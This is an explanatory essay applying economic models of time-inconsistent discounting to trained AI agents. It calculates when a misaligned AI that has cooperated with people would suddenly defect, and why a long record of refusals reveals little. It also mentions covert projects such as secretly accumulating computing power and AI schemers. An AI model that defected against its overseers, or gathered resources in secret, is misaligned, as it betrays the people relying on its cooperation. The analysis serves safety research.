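# Time-inconsistent discounting in trained AI agents and sudden defection

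## Discounting, preference reversals and the question about AI

An agent is time-inconsistent if its later choices depart from its earlier plan although it has learned nothing new. For example, a person might resolve to start saving next month and, when next month comes, make the same resolution again. Economists have had a formal account of this behaviour since the 1950s. It is based on how an agent weighs rewards at different times in the future, and it applies to any agent that trades sooner rewards against later ones. This may include AI systems trained to pursue goals over many steps.

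A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, may still need people to supply power, make chips and repair machines, which would give it long-run reasons to cooperate with them. Those reasons restrain it only if it still acts on them when an immediate gain comes within reach. An agent could prefer continued cooperation to a quick gain on every day except the day it can have the gain immediately. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, warned that theorists of artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system with abilities about as broad as a person's) had assumed this problem away by borrowing the economists' usual discounting formula. They added that rationality, as economists define it, does not rule the problem out, because it requires complete and transitive preferences at each moment but does not require Monday's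 preferences to agree with Tuesday's.

### Discount functions

A discount function D(t) gives the weight that an agent puts on a reward t periods in the future, with D(0) = 1. The agent multiplies each expected reward in a plan by its weight, adds up the products, and picks the plan with the largest total.

Three forms of discounting dominate the literature. Under exponential discounting, which Paul Samuelson proposed in 1937, each further period of delay cuts a reward's weight by the same fraction. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply over short delays and slowly over long ones. Psychologists suggested this form after experiments on animals in the 1960s and 1970s, according to *Present Bias* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2015). Economists mostly preferred the beta-delta form, largely because it is easier to work with. It discounts exponentially by δ but also multiplies every delayed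 reward by β, which is below 1 for an agent with present bias. The percentages below are based on illustrative parameter values.

| Discount function | Weight at delay t | Weight lost by waiting from day 0 to day 1 | Weight lost by waiting from day 30 to day 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, δ = 0.9 | δ^t | 10% | 10% |
| Hyperbolic, k = 1 | 1/(1 + kt) | 50% | 3.1% |
| Beta-delta, β = 0.5, δ = 0.99 | 1 at t = 0, then βδ^t | 50.5% | 1% |

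An exponential discounter, however impatient, applies the same discount rate to every day. O'Donoghue and Rabin derive a quick test from this. If someone who cares 1 percent more about today than about tomorrow discounted exponentially, they would give a reward one year away a weight of 0.99^365, or about 0.026. Nobody values the present nearly 40 times as much as next year, so this person cannot be discounting exponentially. The test depends on already knowing how people value next year. We don't know this about a newly trained AI system, so steep short-run discounting alone would not show whether it discounts exponentially.

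### A reversal between Monday and Tuesday

Miller and Yampolskiy work through the simplest case, in which a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1 + t). On Monday an agent knows that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 is one day away and worth 16 × 1/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30 × 1/3 = 10, so the agent plans to wait. On Tuesday the 16 is available immediately and worth 16, while the 30 is one day away and worth 15, so the agent takes the 16. Only the date has changed between the two days, since the agent has the same discount function, the same rewards to choose from and the same knowledge about them.

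This is a preference reversal. When the present value of each reward is plotted against time, each curve rises as the reward's date approaches, and the small reward's curve crosses above the large one's shortly before the small reward is due. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes evidence from experimental psychology of such crossing curves in people and other animals.

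An exponential discounter cannot reverse its preference in this way. On Monday it prefers the 16 if δ × 16 exceeds δ² × 30, and on Tuesday it does so if 16 exceeds δ × 30. Dividing Monday's condition by δ gives Tuesday's.

A beta-delta agent with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 does reverse. On Monday it values the sooner reward at 8 and the later one at 15, but on Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15. The two present-biased forms differ in when the reversal can happen, which affects how suddenly an agent would defect. Under beta-delta weights, the ranking of two future rewards stays fixed until the sooner one is immediately available, and then it can flip in a single step. Under hyperbolic weights it can flip earlier. With weights of 1/(1 + t), a reward of 16 ranks below a reward of 20 due one day later when the 16 is more than three days away, and above it when the 16 is less than three days away. O'Donoghue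 and Rabin believe that the beta-delta form is closer to human psychology, because most of people's inconsistency is a bias towards the present, but they concede that there is little direct evidence comparing the two.

### Which agents keep their ranking

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, was the first to ask in general which discount functions avoid such reversals. He imagined a person who plans how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time and can revise the plan at any later date. The person still chooses the original plan at every date only if the discount function is exponential (k^t), so that it falls at a constant proportional rate. Strotz called this the harmony case. In 1956, a person who discounts this way weighs 1958 against 1957 just as he will in 1957, so he has no reason to change the plan when 1957 arrives.

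Strotz's result concerns weights that depend on delay, which he distinguished from weights that depend on the calendar date. Someone may put extra weight on champagne next September 26 because it is his birthday, and that extra weight does not change as the day approaches. By contrast, a weight that grows because the day is getting nearer can upset a plan.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to agents whose discount function may itself change as they age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward arriving at step t. The agent is time-consistent exactly when, for every step k, there is a constant α(k) such that

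d(k, t) = α(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

An agent is time-consistent exactly when its later weights are its first weights multiplied by a positive constant. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number changes no ranking, so such an agent never reverses. Conversely, if the ratio of a later date's weight to an earlier date's changes as the agent ages, the agent will reverse its preference between some pair of rewards on those dates. This happens when the earlier reward divided by the later one falls between the old ratio and the new one. In the Monday example, Wednesday's weight is 2/3 of Tuesday's when seen from Monday and 1/2 when seen from Tuesday. If the Wednesday reward is 30, any Tuesday reward between 15 and 20 therefore produces a reversal. Below 15 the agent prefers to wait on both days, and above 20 it prefers the Tuesday reward on both days. So a time-inconsistent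 agent may behave faultlessly for a long time simply because it is never offered a choice in the range where it would reverse.

If the weights depend only on delay, the condition requires a constant ratio between one period's weight and the next, so only exponential discounting satisfies it. If the weights can depend on the date, other schemes satisfy it too. For example, an agent is time-consistent if it counts every reward fully until a fixed final step and nothing after it. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead is time-inconsistent, because the last step it counts moves later as time passes. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that counts only the current step and the next, in an environment where the reward for stopping is 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, and slightly more at each later step. At every step the agent prefers to stop one step later, so it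 never stops and gets no reward. They note that many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth and seldom have serious problems of this kind, presumably because few games have such a reward structure.

They also proved that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little by the standards of its original plan, so rounding errors in an exponential function are harmless. But their bound on the loss is a sum over steps, and they constructed a case that comes close to reaching it, so small inconsistencies can add up over a long run.

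### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

In much of the experimental work on reversals, the experimenter asks in one sitting about a pair of near rewards and a pair of distant ones, then infers whether people would later change their plans without observing them do so. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, showed what that inference assumes by separating three properties. We can state them using the Monday example, with its rewards of 16 and 30 a day apart.

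- **Stationarity:** adding the same delay to both options changes nothing. On Monday, the agent answers "16 today or 30 tomorrow?" the same way as "16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday?"
- **Time invariance:** the same choice gets the same answer on any date. The agent answers "16 today or 30 tomorrow?" on Tuesday as it did on Monday.
- **Time consistency:** the agent ranks the same dated rewards the same way whenever it considers them. It answers "16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday?" on Tuesday as it did on Monday.

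Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Suppose time invariance and time consistency hold. Tuesday's choice between 16 at once and 30 a day later must then match both Monday's choice between 16 on Monday and 30 on Tuesday and Monday's choice between 16 on Tuesday and 30 on Wednesday. Monday's two choices therefore match each other, as stationarity requires. The hyperbolic agent is time-invariant, since it would take 16 today over 30 tomorrow on any day of the week, but it violates both stationarity and time consistency.

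Without time invariance, an agent can give stationary answers and still be time-inconsistent, or the reverse. An agent that discounts exponentially with δ = 0.9 on Monday and δ = 0.5 on Tuesday gives stationary answers on each day, yet on Monday it plans to wait for the 30 and on Tuesday it takes the 16. Halevy found people like this by having students choose between $100 and a slightly different sum a week later. They chose at the start, both for the present and for four weeks ahead, and again when the four weeks were up. Of 117 students in the main experiment, 61 were time-inconsistent, and 25 of those had given stationary answers at the start. Another 15 gave non-stationary answers but were time-consistent. Judging the students from a questionnaire at one sitting would have misclassified all 40, and the same limit applies to testing a language model with such questions in a single session.

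The philosopher Schwarz, in *Time consistency and stationarity*, objects that these definitions treat a reward's value as independent of what comes before and after it. Someone who likes an occasional glass of wine may want one today but not in ten days, because he knows he will have had wine the day before. His answer to "wine today?" will change with the date, but he never disagrees with his later self about any particular day. The objection does not refute Halevy's proof, but it means that an observer must check that the surrounding circumstances are the same before drawing conclusions from a changed answer.

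People are present-biased on average, and the size of the bias depends on the reward. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, pooled 86 studies that estimated β and δ. They put β at 0.938 for money (95 percent confidence interval 0.905 to 0.972), after correcting for selective reporting, and at 0.750 for other rewards (0.643 to 0.857). Among the other rewards, the bias was weaker for effort than for things such as consumption. O'Donoghue and Rabin regard money as a poor test. A person who can borrow and save should take whichever payment is worth more at the market interest rate and spend it whenever he likes, so his choice need not reveal how he weighs present against future enjoyment. Reddinger (2025), in *Temptation*, had workers divide tasks between two weeks, either two days ahead or when the work was imminent, and found far greater present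 bias when the consequence was certain as well as immediate.

### Naive, sophisticated and plan-keeping agents

A discount function alone does not determine what a time-inconsistent agent will do, because the agent may or may not foresee its own preference reversals. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) defines the possible cases for artificial agents and illustrates them with the example of a gym. The agent receives a reward of −1 for joining, −16 for exercising one step later, and 30 one step after that, when the benefit arrives. If a reward t steps away is weighted by 1/(1 + t), the whole plan is worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1 before the agent joins. Once it has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, which is less than the 0 it would get by going home.

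A naive agent wrongly expects to keep to its plan, so it joins, then goes home and loses its fee. A sophisticated agent foresees that it would go home, so it never joins. A plan-keeping agent, which Skalse and Abate call resolute, joins and exercises because it keeps applying the weights it had at the start. Under exponential discounting, all three behave identically. O'Donoghue and Rabin also allow for partial naivety, in which an agent foresees only part of its bias.

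A sophisticated agent can also act now to stop its later self from changing the plan. Strotz called this precommitment. In the original choice between 16 and 30, the plan to wait is worth 10 on Monday and the outcome the agent foresees is worth 8, so on Monday it would give up anything less than 2 to put the Tuesday reward out of its reach. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* models consumers who do this by holding assets they cannot sell at short notice.

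When commitment is impossible, the agent can only choose the best plan that it will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game in which each time step has its own player, and the game can have more than one solution. In their environment where the reward for stopping grows slightly at each step, the agent stops at odd-numbered steps in one solution and at even-numbered steps in another. Someone who knew the agent's exact discount weights and that it was sophisticated still could not predict which solution it would follow.

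Foresight can make an agent less patient. Rabin and O'Donoghue (1999), in *Doing It Now or Later*, found that naive people take immediate rewards too soon and that sophistication makes this worse. Suppose we change the Monday example so that the agent can take only one reward and is also offered 9 on Monday. The naive agent turns down the 9 because it expects to collect the 30, which is worth 10 to it on Monday. On Tuesday it takes the 16 instead. The sophisticated agent knows on Monday that if it waited, it would take the 16 on Tuesday. That is worth only 8 to it on Monday, so it takes the 9. Only the plan-keeping agent waits until Wednesday and collects the 30.

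## How present bias turns long restraint into a sudden defection

In the Monday example, the agent gave up one later payment, but an agent that defects against people it cooperates with may give up a stream of later benefits. In a simple model, cooperation gives the agent a benefit of 1 every week forever. Occasionally the agent can defect, which gives it a benefit of G once and nothing afterwards. The agent has beta-delta preferences with δ = 0.99 and β = 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for a real AI system.

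### One gain, two thresholds

When the agent considers a future chance to defect, all the payoffs lie in the future, so β applies equally to both options and cancels out. Counted from the week of the choice, cooperation is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The agent therefore plans to defect only if G exceeds 100.

When the week arrives, the gain is immediate, and so is that week's payment of 1. But β still reduces the later payments, so cooperation is now worth 1 + 0.6 × 99 = 60.4. The agent defects if G exceeds 60.4. If G lies between 60.4 and 100, it plans to refuse but then takes the gain.

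Suppose the agent learns that it will be able to gain 80 by defecting in three weeks. It values that gain at 46.6 and continued cooperation at 58.2, leaving out the payments before then, which it gets either way. A week before the choice, the values are 47.5 and 59.4. On the day, they are 80 and 60.4, so it defects. Its preference for cooperating doesn't weaken as the date approaches, so someone who checked its preferences every week before then would see no warning.

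A consistent agent with the same δ and no present bias would refuse the 80 but take any gain above 100. It too might cooperate for years and then defect at the first gain that large, as it had always planned. A sudden defection is therefore not, by itself, evidence of present bias.

Even a defection at 80 would not show that the agent is present-biased, because it might just be less patient than we thought. Chade, Prokopovych and Smith (2008), in *Repeated games with present-biased preferences*, define an effective discount factor, βδ/(1 − δ + βδ). An exponential discounter with this factor values a constant stream of payments the same as the present-biased agent does. Here the factor is about 0.983. A time-consistent agent with δ = 0.983 would also value cooperation at 60.4 and would accept and refuse exactly the same gains, but it would have planned all along to take the 80.

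The thresholds also depend on how people respond to a defection. The model assumes they never cooperate again. If they withheld cooperation only in the week of the defection and the ten weeks after it, the agent would plan to defect for temptations above 10.5 but would actually defect for those above 6.7. Much smaller temptations could then cause a reversal.

This may explain a result in *Forgiveness, cooperation, and present bias in the infinitely iterated Prisoner's dilemma*, which studies a repeated game where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Present bias made cooperation harder to sustain with forgiving strategies, such as copying the other player's last move, but made no significant difference with a strategy that never forgives. If the gain from defecting in each round is worth only a few rounds of cooperation, the permanent loss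 of cooperation outweighs it with or without the bias.

Chade and colleagues also found that players can always arrange punishments so that a present-biased player's current and future selves agree about what to do. But in their games the possible payoffs are the same in every round. In the model here, temptations vary in size, and an unusually large one can come after a long run of small ones.

### Why such an agent looks patient

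How often the agent defects depends on how large its opportunities are. Suppose their sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 15, so small opportunities are common and large ones are rare. The chance that an opportunity exceeds x is e^(−x/15). With a threshold of 60.4, the agent takes about 1.8 percent of its opportunities. If it kept to its plan and used the threshold of 100, it would take 0.13 percent.

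The present-biased agent's median first defection comes at about the 39th opportunity, compared with about the 545th for an agent that keeps to its plan. Until it defects, its record is perfect and may include refusals of gains worth more than 50 weeks of cooperation. The record also shows no trend, because the agent's chance of defecting is 1.8 percent at every opportunity. When it does defect, there is a 93 percent chance that it had planned to refuse the gain it takes.

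A clean record is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep to its plan. The present-biased agent has a 70 percent chance of refusing all 20 opportunities to defect, compared with 97 percent for the plan-keeping agent. Observing 20 refusals should raise the odds that an agent is the plan-keeping kind by a factor of only 1.4.

Knowing how often and when agents defect doesn't help much either if we don't know how large their opportunities are. A consistent agent with δ = 0.99 would also take 1.8 percent of its opportunities if their mean size were 24.8 instead of 15.

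Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, proved a general result of this kind for someone who must decide when to complete a task before a deadline. The payoff from completing it varies randomly from period to period, and an observer sees only how likely the person is to finish in each period. If that probability never falls as the deadline approaches, the observer can explain it with any β up to 1 and any δ below 1 by assuming a suitable distribution of payoffs, whether the person is sophisticated or fully naive. In one example, a time-consistent person and a person with β = 0.8 have 30 days to pay a parking fine. With slightly different distributions of costs, their chances of paying on any given day differ by less than 0.5 percent.

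Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025), in *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, found that with additional assumptions about payoffs, the data usually determine β and δ, but precise estimates remain difficult. They attribute this difficulty to the assumptions not capturing preference reversals well.

### When the agent foresees its own defections

So far, the agent has compared G with cooperation that lasts forever, ignoring the possibility that it will defect later. A naive agent would reason roughly this way, but a sophisticated agent takes that possibility into account.

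Suppose that a chance worth 80 arrives with probability 0.05 each week, and the agent foresees that it will take it. Let W be the value of the relationship at the start of a future week, before the agent knows whether the chance has arrived, and without applying β. Then

W = 0.05 × 80 + 0.95 × (1 + 0.99W),

which gives W = 83.2 instead of 100. Cooperating today is now worth 1 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 83.2, or about 50.4. A naive agent would still refuse a gain of 55 today, because it expects to refuse the 80 when it comes. The sophisticated agent takes the 55, because it expects the relationship to end soon anyway.

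The sophisticated agent would give up almost 10 today, or ten weeks' worth of cooperation, to commit itself to refusing the 80. If it can't commit, knowing how it will behave later only makes it defect sooner.

A fall in the threshold can also lead to further falls. If chances worth 55 also arrive with probability 0.05 each week, the agent foresees taking those too, and its threshold falls to 42.7. It would then accept a gain of 45, so if chances of that size were also common, the threshold would fall further.

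We can follow this process to its end for the exponential distribution, assuming that one opportunity arrives every week. Let T be the sophisticated agent's threshold and p = e^(−T/15) the share of opportunities above it. Gains above T average T + 15, so the threshold must satisfy

T = 1 + βδW, where W = p(T + 15) + (1 − p)(1 + δW).

Setting β = 1 gives the consistent agent's threshold. The naive agent expects to behave like the consistent agent in the future, so it uses the same W but multiplies it by β.

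| Agent | Defects if the gain exceeds | Share of opportunities taken | Median first defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 101.7 | 0.11% | 610th opportunity |
| Naive | 61.4 | 1.7% | 42nd opportunity |
| Sophisticated, without commitment | 29.0 | 14.5% | 5th opportunity |

The earlier simplification made little difference for the naive agent. Its threshold rises from 60.4 to 61.4 because it now expects to take a very large gain at some point. The sophisticated agent's threshold falls by more than half. In this model, therefore, it is mainly naive agents that show long restraint followed by a sudden defection. A sophisticated agent that cannot commit would probably reveal itself much sooner.

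Rabin and O'Donoghue call this process unwinding. The sophisticated agent that took 9 on Monday, because it foresaw taking the 16 on Tuesday, went through one step of it. Their own example has one more step. A person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 has a coupon for one film, and the films on the next four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to him. If he is naive, he plans to wait for the 13 but takes the 8 on the third Saturday, because the 13 is then worth only 6.5 to him. If he is sophisticated, he foresees on the second Saturday that he would take the 8, which is worth only 4 to him then, so he would take the 5 instead. He foresees that too on the first Saturday, when the 5 is worth only 2.5 to him, so he takes the 3, the worst film.

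They proved that even a very slight present bias can cause a sophisticated person a large loss in this way, because small losses add up over many steps. A naive person with a slight bias can't lose much, since he makes only one mistake. These results assume a limit on the size of each reward and cost.

The unwinding result may not hold in every setting. Rabin and O'Donoghue suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own future behaviour might slow the unwinding, though they do not work this out. They also show that foresight can help when a person can act more than once. With two coupons and films worth 6, 11 and 21, the naive person uses the coupons on the first two films and misses the best one, while the sophisticated person skips the first film to save a coupon for the last. The cooperation model has no counterpart to the second coupon, because the first defection ends the relationship.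 An agent that could defect repeatedly on a small scale might behave differently.

### Harmful projects with early costs

The same bias works in the opposite direction when the loss comes first. Suppose starting a plan loses the agent 10 immediately and gains it 15 a week later. To the agent, starting now is worth −10 + 0.6 × 0.99 × 15 = −1.1, so it doesn't start. Starting next week is worth 0.6 × 0.99 × (−10 + 0.99 × 15) = 2.9, so a naive agent intends to start then. Next week it makes the same calculation and puts the plan off again. A sophisticated agent never starts either, and it correctly expects not to. A consistent agent starts immediately, because the plan is worth 4.9 to it.

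If an AI's harmful project required early effort, such as secretly accumulating computing power, present bias could delay the project indefinitely. The AI would be more likely to seize an immediate gain but less likely to prepare for a large one.

Naive agents delay much more than sophisticated ones. If the plan paid 50 instead of 15, starting now would be worth 19.7, but starting next week would be worth 23.5, so the naive agent would still put it off every week. The sophisticated agent knows it can't rely on starting next week, so it would wait at most 18 weeks. Rabin and O'Donoghue prove that when someone must do something exactly once, a sophisticated person never does it later than a naive person with the same preferences, whether the burden or the reward is immediate. Foresight would thus tend to make a misaligned agent more dangerous, because the agent would grab gains and start burdensome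 projects sooner.

People may still put off a more attractive plan. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models people who can choose among several tasks and are only partly aware of their bias. Such a person may pass up a good option because she plans to do a better one, which she then never completes. She may also procrastinate more on important goals than on unimportant ones.

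Whether an agent gives up on a project also depends on how the project's costs are divided among its tasks. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (Belova, Dementiev and colleagues, 2026) models an agent moving through a network of tasks towards a reward. At each point, the agent counts the next task's cost in full and multiplies all later costs and the reward by β. It gives up if the perceived cost exceeds the perceived reward.

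With β = 0.6, an agent values a future reward of 15 at 9, so it rejects a single task that costs 10. If the same work is split into two tasks costing 5 each, the perceived cost is 5 + 0.6 × 5 = 8 at the start and 5 after the first task. Both are below 9, so the agent finishes the project. Present bias is therefore a much weaker obstacle to a harmful project when the agent can do it in small steps, at least if it cannot postpone each step.

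## The case that trained agents will be time-inconsistent

The calculations above assumed a present-biased agent. Developers normally have no reason to want one, so the bias would probably have to arise as a by-product of training. There are several proposals for how this could happen, some of which rest on theorems about idealised agents. Those theorems do not establish that current language models are time-inconsistent.

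### Counting discount functions

Miller and Yampolskiy write that an AGI's utility function might emerge unpredictably from the system's code, come from human brains, or be chosen deliberately by programmers. If it emerged from the code, they argue, it would "almost certainly" be time-inconsistent, because most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent over time. They add that economists adopted exponential discounting because it was easy to work with, and that Samuelson himself stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

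To make the counting argument more precise, suppose an agent needs a weight for each delay from 1 to 30 days. In general, that takes 30 separate numbers, but an exponential discounter's weight at one day fixes the other 29. If a random process drew each weight independently from a continuous range, the chance of getting an exactly exponential set would be zero.

But the answer changes if the random process draws weights for dates instead of delays. By the condition that Lattimore and Hutter proved, an agent that keeps using the same date weights is time-consistent, whatever those weights are. If training produced random date weights that the agent kept using, the agent would certainly be time-consistent. Miller and Yampolskiy give no reason to think that training is more like drawing weights for delays than drawing weights for dates.

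*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects to counting arguments in general on similar grounds. It responds to the claim that AIs will probably become schemers, which pretend to share their developers' aims, because more possible goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour. Belrose and Pope reply that such arguments treat every possibility as equally likely, and so give contradictory results depending on how one divides up the possibilities.

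They also show that the same reasoning fails for ordinary neural networks. In one experiment, researchers trained a network to add four-digit numbers using 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs, and almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers on most of the other pairs. A function chosen at random from those would almost never add correctly, yet the trained network generalised to new problems.

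One likely reason is that networks are biased towards simple functions even before training. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) reports that networks with randomly set parameters computed simple functions far more often than complex ones. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) reports that this bias was weaker when the random parameters were much more widely spread.

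A bias towards simplicity undermines the counting argument, but it doesn't clearly favour exponential discounting. The hyperbolic function 1/(1 + kt) also has just one parameter, and so does a rule of looking ten steps ahead. One advantage of exponential discounting is that an agent can compute a plan's value one step at a time, by adding today's reward to δ times tomorrow's value.

The count also doesn't measure how large the inconsistency is. Suppose the ratio of one day's weight to the previous day's varies only between 0.989 and 0.991. The agent can then reverse its preference between rewards a day apart only if the earlier one is between 98.9 and 99.1 percent of the later one. In the Monday example, the range was 50 to 67 percent. The count also gives no reason to expect present bias in particular. A random discount function could make an agent more patient as a reward approached, so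 that it planned to take a quick gain and then declined it.

Miller and Yampolskiy note one setting that leads to exponential discounting whatever the agent's other preferences. An agent that can borrow and lend at an interest rate i can turn X today into X(1 + i)^t after t periods, so it should discount money exponentially with δ = 1/(1 + i). But an AI may want things it can't trade this way, such as more computing power or freedom from supervision.

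The counting argument is a good reason not to assume that trained agents will be time-consistent, but it is weak evidence that they will have a strong present bias.

### Combining objectives that discount differently

A better argument for present bias starts with objectives that are each consistent over time. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that chooses each day between work and play. Playing gives a reward of 0.5, which the agent discounts by a factor of 0.5 per day. Working gives a reward of 0.3, which it discounts by a factor of 0.9 per day. The agent compares plans by adding the two discounted totals.

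| Plan | Value from play | Value from work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start working tomorrow. But the next day the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it plays again. It always plans to work the next day and never does, so it ends up following the worst of the four plans.

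This happens because play today is worth 0.5 and work today is worth 0.3, while play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow is worth 0.27. Work on any later day is also worth more than play on that day, so play is worth more only on the current day, whichever day that is.

The mechanism that makes Pitis's agent put off a burden can also make an agent take a smaller gain sooner. *Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (Anchugina, Ryan and Slinko, 2016) repeats an example from the economists Jackson and Yariv. A household has two members, Constantine and Patience, with daily discount factors of 0.5 and 0.8. They choose the option with the higher sum of their discounted values. If they can have 10 each today or 15 each tomorrow, the options are worth 20 and 19.5, so they take the 10. If the same choice is a day away, the options are worth 13 and 13.35, so they plan to wait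 for the 15.

Each member is consistent. Patience would always wait for the 15, and Constantine would always take the 10. But Constantine's weights shrink faster with delay, so Patience has more influence over distant choices. She accounts for half of the household's weight on immediate rewards, 62 percent on rewards a day away, and 91 percent on rewards five days away. An AI might similarly have one drive to finish the current task and another to keep operating for years. If it added them up, the long-term drive would dominate its plans, but the short-term drive would have more influence when a gain was within reach.

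Jackson and Yariv proved that combining exponential discounters with different discount factors always produces present bias. Anchugina and colleagues extended this to discounters who are already present-biased. If their discount functions differ but can be ranked by present bias, a weighted average of them is always more biased than the least biased function. The aggregation argument therefore predicts the direction of the inconsistency, which the count does not.

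The average of many discounters' discount functions can be hyperbolic. If their discount factors δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of δ^t is 1/(1 + t), the discount function in the Monday example.

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus, Gelada and colleagues used this connection to build an agent that learns values for many discount factors at once and combines them, so that it acts on approximately hyperbolic weights. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) criticises the design for ignoring the need for a policy that depends on time, and reports that a time-consistent method performed better. The agent shows that a trained neural network can be time-inconsistent, but its designers chose its discount function. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues also found that learning over many horizons often improved performance even without hyperbolic discounting.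 That may encourage other developers to train agents to learn over many horizons, but those agents needn't act on the combined values.

### Pitis's theorem

Pitis proved that the problem extends beyond adding up work and play. He asked whether any rule for combining objectives could satisfy the following conditions.

- **Rational choice under uncertainty:** at any given time, the agent and each objective rank gambles in a way that is equivalent to maximising an expected value.
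- **Dynamic consistency:** the agent's ranking of plans is time-consistent.
- **Pareto indifference:** if every objective is indifferent between two options, so is the agent.
- **Technical conditions:** the rule must work for any set of objectives, including those with different discount factors, and every objective must be able to affect the result.

He also assumed that rewards are Markovian, meaning they depend on the current state and action but not on earlier events. No rule can meet all these conditions if the agent has at least three ways of behaving, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

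The proof uses the economist John Harsanyi's theorem that rational choice and Pareto indifference imply that the agent's value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, plus a constant. Two of these objectives have weights w₁ and w₂ and discount factors γ₁ and γ₂. Dynamic consistency implies that the agent also has its own discount factor, γ. If objective 2 values two plans for tomorrow onwards equally, while objective 1 values the first plan more by g, we can calculate today's value of that difference in two ways.

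- Objective 1 discounts g to γ₁g, and the agent multiplies this by objective 1's weight, giving w₁γ₁g.
- Tomorrow the difference will be worth w₁g to the agent, and today the agent discounts that to γw₁g.

The two answers must be equal, so γ = γ₁. The same argument with the objectives swapped gives γ = γ₂, so an agent can meet the conditions only if γ₁ = γ₂.

Economists had found closely related results. *Decreasing Impatience* (2021) credits Zuber, as well as Jackson and Yariv, with showing that a weighted sum of different exponential discounters can't be time-consistent. Other economists have avoided the problem by weakening the Pareto condition.

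Pitis avoids this inconsistency by having the agent store only one extra number for each objective, its current weight. At each step, the agent multiplies each weight by that objective's discount factor. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, their weights on the second day are 0.5 and 0.9. Playing is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The agent calculated the same values the day before, so it sticks to its plan to work. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (2016) describes a similar solution for groups of people, whose weights must change over time according to a specific rule.

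The drawback is that the first day's preferences govern all the later ones. After ten days, the weight on play has fallen to about 0.001 and the weight on work to 0.35, so the agent barely considers play. Pitis thinks this is a mistake if preferences change, because people today should not have to carry out their ancestors' wishes. As a compromise, he suggests that the agent gradually move its weights back towards people's current preferences.

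He tests this in a version of the example where preferences shift over ten steps, from wanting to play now to wanting to play occasionally. A fully consistent agent plays once and then works forever, which is worth 3.200 by the first day's standards. An agent that gives 90 percent of the weight to past preferences at each update plays once, works for 14 steps and then plays every tenth step, which is worth 3.105 by the same standards. Developers who want an AI to follow people's current wishes might therefore accept some inconsistency.

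The theorem shows that a model whose objectives have different discount factors must violate at least one of the conditions. This doesn't show that language models are present-biased, because a model could violate a condition by ignoring one objective or by using its memory as Pitis suggests. The earlier text in an episode gives a language model some record of the past, although training may not teach it to adjust the weights on its objectives correctly. A developer can also avoid the problem by applying the same discount factor to every reward. Pitis notes that reinforcement learning researchers have often assumed equal discount factors when combining tasks, without justifying the assumption.

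Pitis extends his results to systems that choose partly at random, including language models, by treating the options a system chooses more often as the ones it values more. He says that he makes this extension for practical reasons, and that principles of rationality do not justify it as they do his main theorem. Whether current models have learned objectives with different discount factors is a separate empirical question.

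### Planning a fixed number of steps ahead

An agent may also be time-inconsistent because it always plans the same number of steps ahead. For example, Lattimore and Hutter's two-step planner never stops, because stopping one step later always earns slightly more reward. Looking further ahead would not help. An agent that planned over 100 steps would always find it best to stop at the last of them, and that step would keep moving later.

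By contrast, an exponential discounter stops. The rewards for stopping at successive steps are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on. With δ = 0.9, their discounted values at the first step are 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, and later rewards are worth still less. The agent therefore stops at the third step and collects 3/4.

The fixed-lookahead planner is time-inconsistent, but in the opposite direction from present bias. Suppose it counts ten weeks, including the current one, and cooperation is worth 1 per week. If a chance to defect is three weeks away, the agent counts only seven weeks of cooperation from that date, so it plans to defect for any gain above 7. When the chance arrives, it counts ten weeks and defects only for a gain above 10. If the gain is between 7 and 10, it therefore plans to defect but ends up cooperating.

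Such an agent might still be dangerous. Because it ignores any harm to itself more than ten weeks away, it would take gains that a more far-sighted agent would refuse. But this is ordinary short-sightedness, and the agent would not be abandoning an earlier plan to cooperate.

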